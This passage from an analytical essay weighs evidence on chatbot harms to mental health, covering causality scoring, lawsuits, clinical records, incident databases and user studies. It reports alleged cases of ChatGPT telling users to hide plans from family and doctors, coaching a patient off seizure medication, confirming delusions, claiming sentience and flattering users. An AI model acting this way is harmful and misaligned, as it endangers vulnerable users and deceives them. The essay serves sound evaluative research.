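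The Naranjo scale, which Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, assigns points to the answers to similar questions. A reaction is definite at 9 or more points, probable at 5 to 8, possible at 1 to 4, and doubtful at 0 or less. The scale wasn't designed for chatbots, so applying it to Raine's death is only an exercise, and doing so assumes the alleged facts are true.

| Question | Yes | No | Raine |
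|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| Did the event come after the exposure? | +2 | −1 | Yes: +2 |
| Did it improve on stopping? | +1 | 0 | Cannot apply: 0 |
| Did it return on restarting? | +2 | −1 | Cannot apply: 0 |
| Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 | Yes: −1 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Cannot apply: 0 |
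| Was the drug in the blood at a toxic level? | +1 | 0 | No equivalent: 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | Arguably yes: +1 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug? | +1 | 0 | Unknown: 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
| Total | | | 3, "possible" |

The World Health Organization's categories give the same answer. Two of the judgments in the table can change it.

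If an investigator had examined the rest of Raine's life and ruled out other causes, the fifth question would score +2 instead of −1. The total would be 6, and the case "probable". Ruling out those causes requires evidence from outside the log. If the outcome were instead his suicidal thoughts rather than his death, the second question would score −1 instead of +2, because the thoughts began years before the exposure. The total would be 0, and the case "doubtful". Voluntary drug reports have the same difficulty when the patient already had the illness.

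### What a transcript answers and what it leaves open

A transcript records the timing and amount of use far better than a drug report, whose writer may not remember the date of the first dose. Raine's log shows the minute of each message, the length of every session and his hours of use per month. It also contains the exact wording, so an investigator can read each reply that might have affected Raine and see what he wrote next. A drug report has no equivalent record of what the tablets did in the patient's body.

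Exact timing is less informative for heavy chatbot use than for a vaccine. Infants received RotaShield on a few known days, but someone who uses a chatbot for hours every day will almost always have used it shortly before any event in their life, whether or not the chatbot contributed to that event.

The direction of cause can also be unclear when dose and symptoms rise together. A patient whose pain is getting worse takes more painkillers, and a person who is becoming more unwell may write more to a chatbot. Raine's use of ChatGPT and his flagged messages rose together, which could mean that ChatGPT was harming him, that he turned to it more as he became more unwell, or both.

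A log records when someone stops writing but not why, so a change the company imposes on everyone would be a better test of whether stopping helps. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, for reasons unrelated to any one user's condition. The company could compare what the same people wrote before and after that date. Most presumably moved to a newer model, so the comparison would be closer to switching drugs than to stopping one.

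A transcript is weakest as evidence about other causes of the harm. Raine told ChatGPT that his grandmother and his dog had recently died, so the log contains two possible contributors. It would not contain anything he kept to himself, and in several of the lawsuits the most useful facts came from outside the log.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents allege GPT-4o drew up a schedule to take her off her seizure medicine in about 25 days and urged her not to tell her doctors. According to the complaint, her drug level after death was a fifth of the minimum effective level, and the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI had not yet answered in court.

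If these facts are correct, Wan's case for causation is stronger than Raine's, because there is evidence at each step from the advice to the missing medicine to the death. The log is evidence only of the advice. Even then, people with epilepsy sometimes die this way while taking their medicine, and she might have stopped taking it without the chatbot's advice.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his family's account that he had used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years before he began discussing philosophy with it that January. The family says a police investigation found no history of mental illness or family conflict. This is evidence about other possible causes, but it comes from one side of a lawsuit, and an undiagnosed illness would not appear in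 his history.

Some complaints mention other possible causes. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the complaint says he had divorced in 2018 and struggled with alcohol. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's lawsuit continue alongside a separate one over his mother's death, but the ruling was procedural and did not decide what caused the deaths.

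### Why a collection of cases gives neither a rate nor a cause

The 19 logs and 33 lawsuits have no denominator, so they can't be used to calculate how often harm occurs. They come from people who realised that a chatbot might be involved, still had the text, and found a researcher or a lawyer. If Raine's parents had not looked at his devices, there would have been no case. Cases known only from clinics or the press have the same limitations.

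The cases also lack a background rate for comparison. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Among 100 million users with average risk, roughly 14,000 would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and many of them would have written to it in their last days. A few dozen logs from people who died by suicide could therefore come from a harmless product with that many users, or they could equally be a small fraction of the deaths that a harmful product caused.

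A comparison group is missing too. Suppose that 100 of a service's 1 million users become delusional, and that the chatbot claimed to be sentient in conversations with 95 of them, about the same proportion as in the study by Moore and colleagues. What this means depends on everyone else:

| Users who saw a claim of sentience | Delusional users per 100,000 who saw one | Delusional users per 100,000 who did not |
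|---|---|---|
| 100,000 of 1 million | 95 | 0.6 |
| 950,000 of 1 million | 10 | 10 |

The 19 logs are compatible with both rows, even though the claims are associated with about 170 times the risk in the first and no difference in risk in the second.

Finding that something happened "at least once" is especially weak evidence when people use a chatbot this heavily. The participants averaged about 20,600 messages each, roughly half of them from the chatbot. Even if it claimed sentience in only one message in 1,000, someone who received 10,000 messages would almost certainly see such a claim. A fair comparison would need users who wrote just as much and did not become delusional.

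### What to look for in wider logs

The cases are much better at suggesting how a chatbot might do harm. The Raine and Wan complaints both allege that a chatbot advised a user to hide a plan from people who could stop it, and someone who had never read such logs might not think to search for replies like that. An operator can then count such replies across all its conversations, as regulators use a few well-documented drug reports to decide what to study in health records.

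| Pattern in the cases | What an operator could count |
|---|---|
| Chatbot discourages the user from telling family or doctors | How often this happens when users mention self-harm or changing their medicine |
| Chatbot claims sentience after the user expresses love | How often it does so, among heavy users with and without signs of delusion |
| Crisis resources appear in some replies and not others | The share of suicidal messages that get a referral, early and late in long conversations |
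| A last photograph scores 0% after months of warnings | How many dangerous items a classifier misses when it sees them without the user's history |

The second row would supply the missing comparison group, and the third would test OpenAI's own statement about long exchanges.

Outside researchers cannot do this work without the companies' help. Moore and colleagues ask developers to share anonymised cases of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, as well as borderline cases where a worrying pattern led to no reported harm. The borderline cases may be more useful, because they would show which patterns in the 19 logs also occur in people who were not harmed.

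## Harms found in clinical notes, news reports and incident databases

Harm can also come to light when nobody has the chat log. A psychiatrist may hear about a chatbot from a patient, or a journalist from a grieving family. They often know what happened to the user afterwards, which the operator usually doesn't, but they know less about what the chatbot wrote and don't know how many people used it without trouble.

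### Psychiatric records in Denmark

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched clinical notes from the Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region for mentions of chatbots. The search covered more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients from September 2022 to June 2025, according to Petrova (2026) in *AI and mental health*, an article on the news site PsyPost. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings generated by ChatGPT, such as "ChatJPT".

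The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes separately, discussed any disagreements, and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 of these cases. In six, the chatbot appeared to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about methods of self-harm. Five patients had used chatbots to fixate on calories, which made their eating disorders worse. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as for company or to learn about their symptoms, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

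Summaries of the study give different figures for how many people it covered. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, gives 1.5 million. That is close to the 1.4 million people Petrova says the service is responsible for, but the researchers searched only the records of people who had been its patients. Reiter also writes that the harm affected less than 0.1% of patients, which is consistent with 38 of 54,000 (0.07%).

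This 0.07% is not the rate of harm among chatbot users, because nobody knows how many of the 54,000 patients used a chatbot. Staff do not routinely ask, so the notes mention chatbot use only when it happened to come up. The study is compatible with very different rates. If 10,000 of the patients used chatbots and staff recorded one in ten cases of harm, there were 380 cases, or 3.8% of users. If 30,000 used them and staff recorded half of the cases, there were 76, or 0.25% of users.

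The share of recorded users who came to harm, 38 of 126 or 30%, is probably too high, because clinicians have more reason to record that a chatbot agreed with a patient's delusion than that it suggested a recipe. The search terms also missed patients whose notes named only a product other than ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so patients who left the service in the first few months had little chance to use it.

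Pharmacy records cover every prescription, but these notes recorded chatbot use about as haphazardly as voluntary reports record suspected side effects. Although the study draws on hospital records, it therefore has the weaknesses of voluntary reports.

The study also lacks a background rate for how often delusions worsen without chatbot use. They often worsen in people with psychotic illnesses, and the researchers accept that these patients might have deteriorated anyway. Østergaard nonetheless argues that psychiatrists now know enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. That seems sensible advice for clinicians, who have to make decisions before the evidence is complete, but the 38 cases are only a signal of possible harm that needs further study. Østergaard had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a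 review of patients' chatbot use, so his team was looking for something it already suspected.

### Single cases from clinics

Doctors also publish individual cases. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and moved on to very personal questions. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and was working full time.

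This is one of the stronger cases because the man's history, physical examination and lack of drug use rule out several other explanations. However, mania often first appears in early adulthood, and the intense chatbot use could have been an early symptom. His recovery does not establish that the chatbot use caused the mania, since he also received medication and hospital care.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes the chatbot as one of several factors in the patient's illness, not the main cause. It suggests that clinicians ask patients which models they use, how often and for what, and how this affects their work and relationships. If the Danish service had asked everyone these questions, it would have had its denominator, the number of patients who used chatbots. It might still not have known what the chatbots wrote, because *The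 Parallel Consultation* points out that some patients mention using a chatbot but not what they tell it.

### A poisoning that began with table salt

A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, report that his blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. Bromide poisoning was once fairly common because many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide, but it is now rare.

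The man first told staff that he took no medicines or supplements. As he improved, he explained that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had spent three months using sodium bromide, which he bought online, in place of table salt (sodium chloride). He recovered over a three-week stay.

The evidence that bromide made him ill is very good, but the evidence about ChatGPT is much weaker because the doctors had no access to his conversation log and could never be certain what answer he received. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning. That makes the man's account plausible. However, he may have used a different model, the doctors did not know his exact question, and they note that he had probably read about a swap meant for other purposes, such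 as cleaning.

Later accounts are more definite. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states that the chatbot suggested he swap the two salts. It also states that his doctors tried "the same question", but they could not have known whether it was the same.

OpenAI, by contrast, could have read the exact advice if it still held the conversation. But a question about replacing chloride would hardly look like a crisis, and the log would not show that the patient took bromide for three months unless he mentioned it. The hospital found the harm because it could test his blood. Knowing about the case, OpenAI could search its logs for similar questions and count how often ChatGPT had suggested bromide without a warning.

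### What reaches the newspapers

Most people know of these harms from the news. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), a review in *JMIR Mental Health*, covers 71 articles about 36 cases. The researchers searched Google News for English and French articles about a specific person whose mental health had worsened around the time they used a chatbot. All the included articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026.

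Of the 61 articles with a clearly coded outcome, 35 were about a death by suicide and 12 about a psychiatric hospital stay. Among those that gave the person's age and the severity of the harm, 19 of 21 about minors described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. These figures count articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. The review's abstract nevertheless refers to some of them as cases.

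In the Danish notes, by contrast, worsening delusions were the most common harm, and eating disorders were among the others. News editors are unlikely to cover a patient who counts calories with a chatbot. Lawsuits also shape the coverage by giving journalists named people and documents to quote. Of the 45 articles with information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit.

The researchers also recorded what evidence each article relied on and how it described the chatbot's part:

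| Main evidence | "Alleged" | "Contributed to" | "Caused" | Other or unclear | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs or screenshots | 23 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 34 |
| Family testimony | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Lawsuit or complaint | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Several sources | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Police or medical record | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other or unknown | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 33 | 14 | 5 | 9 | 61 |

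In 19 of the 61 articles (31%), the journalist wrote that the chatbot had caused or contributed to the harm. None of the 19 relied mainly on a police or medical record. Over half of the articles used "alleged", which is fair for an untested claim, though the researchers had expected many to claim more than their evidence allowed.

The articles' omissions are a bigger problem. Only four of the 71 explicitly mentioned another possible explanation, and more than half did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness. Readers will probably still blame the chatbot if an article says "alleged" throughout but never mentions an earlier illness or a recent loss.

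Some of the review's claims go beyond its data. For example, its conclusion describes severe outcomes as apparently rare, but news reports can't show how common an outcome is.

### Two databases and a support group

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both collect public reports of harm from all kinds of AI. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database and 9,218 in the monitor, which also lists 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm.

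Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. Most submissions are news articles. Of 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, so the collection depends heavily on what those people read. The OECD monitor takes groups of news articles from a commercial service and sorts them with language models. It treats articles that appear more than four days apart as potentially separate events, so one death can become several entries when the lawsuit and the trial bring new stories.

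Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: estimated instances of harm in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: separate cases, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |

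Two entries account for nearly all of the rise in the second row. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. A company's count from its logs therefore became part of an "incident" after news outlets reported it, and made 2025 look thousands of times worse than 2024.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event must pass six stages to enter an AI incident database. It has to be detectable, someone has to recognise AI's part in it, a record has to exist, the record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If half of the harms that reached each stage passed it, 1.6% would enter the database. If 60% did, 4.7% would. Slightly more attention at every stage could triple the count without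 any increase in harm, much as a news story can increase reports about a drug. Sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers get through most easily.

Like collections of drug reports, these databases do not record how many people used a system, and one entry can represent one person or many. The bromide case is one incident in the AI Incident Database. The 38 Danish patients are also one incident in the OECD monitor, titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*. In that entry's explanation, a language model wrote that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health and suicides, but the Danish researchers wrote only of potentially harmful consequences.

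The Human Line Project takes accounts directly from the people involved. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, its founder started it in March 2025, while his uncle was in hospital, and looked for similar stories on Reddit. It runs an online support group, does research and works with lawyers suing AI companies. Irish Tech News, quoting a *Guardian* article from March 2026, reports that the project had collected stories from 22 countries, including 15 suicides, 90 hospital stays and six arrests.

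People who join the group, like those who sue, already suspect a chatbot of causing harm. The same person can also appear in several collections. A man called Brooks helped found the group, appeared in a newspaper article that brought in another member, and later sued OpenAI, according to Michigan Public (2026) and The Hustle. A study of 19 full transcripts also recruited participants through the project. Someone who found the same story in the news, a lawsuit, a database and a transcript study might count it as four cases, or think that four sources had independently confirmed it.

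### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

Drugs mostly harm the people who take them, but a chatbot user's delusion can also cost the family its savings or end a marriage. Tom Millar, a 53-year-old former prison officer in Canada, came to believe that he had found a single theory of the universe. According to The Straits Times' *‘I applied to be pope’* (2026), he spent up to 16 hours a day with ChatGPT and spent his savings on things such as a $10,000 telescope. Doctors twice admitted him to a psychiatric ward against his will, and his wife then left him. OpenAI's log would contain his theories, but it would include his wife's experience only as he described it.

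Relatives often notice the problem first, because a person with a delusion does not think anything is wrong. Since 2023, Østergaard has received many messages from chatbot users and "especially from their relatives", according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Michigan Public reports that the Human Line group has around 200 members, including relatives and friends. A company that collects feedback only through its app will miss relatives and friends who don't have their own accounts.

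Other third parties have no connection with a user. The Straits Times reports that an 18-year-old Canadian killed eight people in 2026, and that OpenAI faces lawsuits over its decision not to report his earlier ChatGPT use. The log could have provided warning of the attack, but it would not have recorded the deaths. Some systems harm people who never use them, such as someone the police wrongly arrest because of a face-recognition match. Of the kinds of evidence covered so far, only outside reports, including news stories and lawsuits, can contain accounts from these people or their families.

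Relatives can also be wrong about what caused the harm. Someone whose marriage was already failing may find it easiest to blame a chatbot, and Millar's case also involved post-traumatic stress from his prison work. An investigator would want both the family's account and the log, since each contains facts missing from the other.

### Collecting reports about one system

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose something closer to the American vaccine database. People would send in reports about one AI system, and an administrator would combine them, look for patterns and act on the findings. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, collects news events about every kind of system, so analysts can do little more than count them. Anthropic's tool for sampling Claude conversations covers one system, but it does not show which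 conversations users considered harmful.

Dai and colleagues allow reports from a user's family and friends. In one of their examples, a person writes that the model has been telling their partner for two weeks that the partner is a "chosen one". A report could also include the chat transcript, which would have answered the main question in the bromide case.

Dai and colleagues use OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o as an example of what user complaints can achieve. Users posted examples of ChatGPT flattering them, agreeing with conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medicines, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But examples of the flattery were also funny and easy to post, which helped them spread. At about the same time, people on Reddit described partners and relatives who had developed severe delusions after weeks of use, and OpenAI took no comparable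 public action. Dai and colleagues think one reason may be that Reddit threads and magazine articles emphasise individual stories, while the mass of posts on Twitter showed that the flattery affected many users. They add that the delusions were probably harder to fix than an update that OpenAI could reverse.

A company that runs the reporting system for its own chatbot knows when it changed the model and how many people used it, so it could calculate reports per user, but it could also ignore the results. A government or charity would be more independent but would have little information beyond the reports. It could still compare what share of each chatbot's reports involve delusions, as drug regulators do with side effects, though publicity would distort that comparison too.

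Dai and colleagues leave the question of who reports and why to further research, and adding up more reports does not answer it.

### What companies have to report

Reiter argues that coverage is very uneven because reporting is voluntary, and that most people have never heard of the Human Line Project or the AI Incident Database. Many countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines and medical devices, so he thinks governments should require chatbot companies to report safety problems and make it easy for users to do so, perhaps through existing product safety systems. At present, users' feedback goes to the companies, which treat it as commercially sensitive.

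Some duties do exist. Mengesha and colleagues describe the position in May 2026:

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that make or use "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control of a model | State authorities |
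| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same small group | Much the same | State authorities |

They found no other jurisdiction that required, or even encouraged, reports specifically about AI. None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, and the EU doesn't have to combine the ones its different offices receive. The EU's definition of a serious incident also excludes many harms that most people would call serious. The American laws concern disasters, so they ordinarily wouldn't cover one user's psychosis or suicide.

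Reiter is right that a wider reporting duty would help, but experience with medicines suggests its effect would be limited. Drug companies already have to report side effects, yet most go unrecorded because a company can only pass on what patients and doctors tell it. A chatbot company also has conversation logs, so it could report cases that nobody had complained about, but it would need a rule for which cases to report. If OpenAI had to report every user with explicit signs of suicidal planning, its own estimate implies nearly 1.3 million reports a week. In five weeks, that would be more than the FDA receives in a year for all the products it monitors, and too many for anyone to read.

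A more workable rule might cover deaths, hospital stays and other serious outcomes that a user, relative, doctor or lawyer reports to the company. The company could attach the relevant part of the log, so regulators would have both the outcome and the conversation for the same person. They would also hold some of that person's most private writing, so lawmakers would need to decide who may read it and whether a relative can consent for a user who has died or is too ill to do so.

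## Studies that connect chatbot use to later outcomes

Even if companies had to send regulators the conversation behind every reported death or hospital stay, regulators would learn little about users who stayed well. To estimate how often chatbot use is followed by harm, researchers have to choose a group of users first, record how each person uses the chatbot, and then find out how everyone in the group is doing. A few studies since 2025 have tried this. Most ask people how they feel, and none checks the answers against hospital or death records.

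### Joining ChatGPT logs to a survey

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, studied people who talk to ChatGPT aloud using Advanced Voice Mode. They compared "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, with a random sample of its users. They used 25 classifiers to label more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, requests for emotional support and pet names. Nobody read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels, each tied to an internal user number. They linked the same numbers to 4,076 replies to a pop-up survey on ChatGPT's website.

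A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional use. Most power users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered them more often, which is some evidence that the labels measure something real. However, that comparison includes only the roughly 400 users who answered the survey and held over 80% of their conversations in English.

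The researchers also followed heavy users over three months and fitted a trend line to each person's labels. Most trends were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. OpenAI did not know what else had happened in these people's lives, so Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as a divorce, caused the rise.

The survey covered people's views of ChatGPT, not their well-being, and only volunteers answered it. The study is more useful for showing that an operator can link its logs to outside information about the same people without its staff reading their messages.

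### A trial in which everyone used ChatGPT

The same team ran a randomised trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that the groups should differ only in what the researchers change. They recruited 2,539 people and paid $100 to each person who finished. Each participant got a ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned each person to an engaging voice, a neutral voice or text only, and to conversations about set personal topics, set practical topics or anything they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

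The main results changed when the researchers updated their report. In the first summary, by Phang and colleagues, users of either voice were less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same amount of time on ChatGPT. The updated report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found no significant effect of the assigned versions or topics, although the conversations differed between groups.

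The updated result is safer to rely on because participants chose how long to talk after the random assignment. Suppose the engaging voice kept casual users talking for 20 minutes when they would have typed for five. The 20-minute voice users would then include many casual users, while the 20-minute text users would mostly be people who badly wanted to talk, so the two groups would differ despite the random assignment.

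The trial had no group without a chatbot, so finding no difference between versions of ChatGPT doesn't mean ChatGPT had no effect. By the end, participants were on average less lonely and also saw less of other people, but nobody knows how much of either change would have happened anyway. Only 981 of the 2,539 participants finished. If people whom the chatbot upset were more likely to quit, the results look better than they should.

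### Heavier use and worse outcomes

Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this result does not establish that more use does more harm, as a higher dose of a drug can. A bad month may have led some people both to talk to ChatGPT more and to become lonelier.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 participants have a bad month, and that ChatGPT has no effect on anyone:

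| | Heavy users | Of these, lonelier at the end | Light users | Of these, lonelier at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad month (200 people) | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Ordinary month (800 people) | 100 | 10 | 700 | 70 |
| All | 200 | 50 (25%) | 800 | 110 (14%) |

Within each row, heavy and light users are equally likely to end up lonelier. Overall, heavy users are nearly twice as likely to, because half of them had a bad month, compared with an eighth of light users. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct for this if the bad month began after the first questionnaire. The trial first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so those measurements may already have included some effect of ChatGPT.

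A trial could show whether heavier chatbot use causes harm by assigning how much people use chatbots. Researchers could hardly tell people to spend three hours a day on something they suspect is harmful, but they could ask a random half of a group of heavy users to stop for a month and then compare the two halves.

Trials of this size could still miss rare harms. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 participants. If a chatbot caused a psychotic episode in one user in 1,000, a group of 183 users would have about a 17% chance of including at least one case. The 981 people in the ChatGPT trial would have about a 63% chance, but a single case would be weak evidence that the chatbot caused it.

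### A year with AI companions

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented companions. They surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. They asked how much the chatbot had become part of daily life, how much people used it for company, and how much they told it about themselves. They measured well-being in both surveys, and in the second they asked how much time people spent with others in person.

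People who used Character.AI intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and they also relied on it more for company and confided in it more. However, after adjusting for earlier well-being and later use, the researchers found no significant direct association between heavy use at the start and well-being a year later.

They did find an indirect association, which they expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. People whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and each additional standard deviation of that time went with 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives about −0.02 standard deviations, a tiny difference that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile of well-being.

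The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time. Someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and talk to a chatbot more, which would produce the same results. The paper's subtitle, *Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction*, suggests a causal chain that this design can't establish.

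The study also lost 743 of its 1,182 participants, or 63%. Anyone who had been hospitalized or died would not have answered the second survey. The researchers could at least have seen from Character.AI's logs which of the 743 were still using the service.

### Users of a chatbot built for mental health

Slingshot AI designed the chatbot Ash for mental-health support. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) linked Ash usage logs to questionnaires that 1,284 new users filled in at the start and after four weeks (*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*). Three of the four researchers are affiliated with Slingshot AI.

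| Average score | Start | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 4.96 | 5.46 |
| Satisfaction with relationships (1 to 9) | 4.50 | 5.03 |
| Sleep quality (0 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.02 |
| Days out of the house in the past week | 4.83 | 5.10 |
| Belief in having special abilities (1 to 4) | 2.19 | 2.18 |

The first four improvements are modest but unlikely to be due to chance. However, the study had no comparison group. People tend to download a mental-health app when they feel bad, and many would feel somewhat better a month later without it. The study also included only people who completed both questionnaires, so it left out anyone who disliked Ash and deleted it in the first week.

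The last row was a check for harm, since a chatbot that flatters its users might inflate their view of themselves. The result is reassuring only about the typical user, because ten people could have gone from the lowest score to the highest and raised the average by just 0.02.

People who used Ash on more days, in more sessions or for more minutes had better scores at week four, although each measure explained only about 1% of the differences between people. In the ChatGPT trial, heavier use went with worse outcomes. Heavy use may be good for people when the chatbot is designed for mental health but not when it is a general one. The same results would also appear if neither chatbot had any effect, but lonely people talked to ChatGPT more and people who were already recovering found it easier to use Ash daily.

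*Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) did include people who had not used Ash. Three of its four authors are also at the company. The researchers e-mailed a survey to 5,879 people who had used Ash regularly for six months and 15,270 who had signed up but used it once at most. They analysed the replies from the 169 users and 73 non-users who had a chronic illness.

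Users were less likely to report repeated urgent-care visits (9.5% against 23.3%) and missing work or school monthly for mental-health reasons (24.2% against 45.2%). They were more likely to say they usually took their medicines as prescribed (91.7% against 76.4%). Visits to emergency departments, family doctors and therapists did not differ significantly.

Only 4.5% of the invited users and 0.7% of the invited non-users completed the survey. People organised enough to keep using an app for six months may also be organised enough to refill a prescription. The researchers call their findings preliminary. Insurance claims could have confirmed the urgent-care visits, but a randomised comparison would be needed to show whether Ash prevented any.

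### Good answers that did not become good decisions

Counting good and bad replies in a log would be a fair guide to outcomes if people acted on the good ones. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether people do, with 1,298 adults in the UK, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

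| Where a relevant condition appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model's answer when it received the whole scenario | 90.8% to 99.2%, depending on the model |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for chatbot users. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, and about 43% of all choices were right.

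Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16, the user's first message gave only some of the symptoms, and the user mentioned more later in only seven of those. The models' replies also contained mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in nearly the same words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

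Users often did not use the models' correct suggestions. The models mentioned about two possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. In users' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were right, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

An operator with these logs would have found a relevant condition in about two thirds of the conversations. It would not have known what the user decided or which symptoms the user had left out. The researchers knew which symptoms were missing only because doctors had written the scenarios. Simulated patients would not have supplied this information either. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the chatbots scored better than they had with people, and the two sets of results matched only weakly.

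Reiter leaves this study out of his list of evidence on real-world harm because the participants were pretending to be patients. Real patients care much more about the answer and probably have their own knowledge and preconceptions, and he has seen them behave differently from pretend patients in other settings. This is a good reason not to apply the percentages to the public. Someone who actually has the headache may describe it more fully, or may be too frightened to. The three models are also old now, and newer ones may be better at asking about symptoms the user left out. His objection does less to weaken the general finding that a correct answer in the chat doesn't guarantee a correct decision by the user, so researchers have to measure the two separately.

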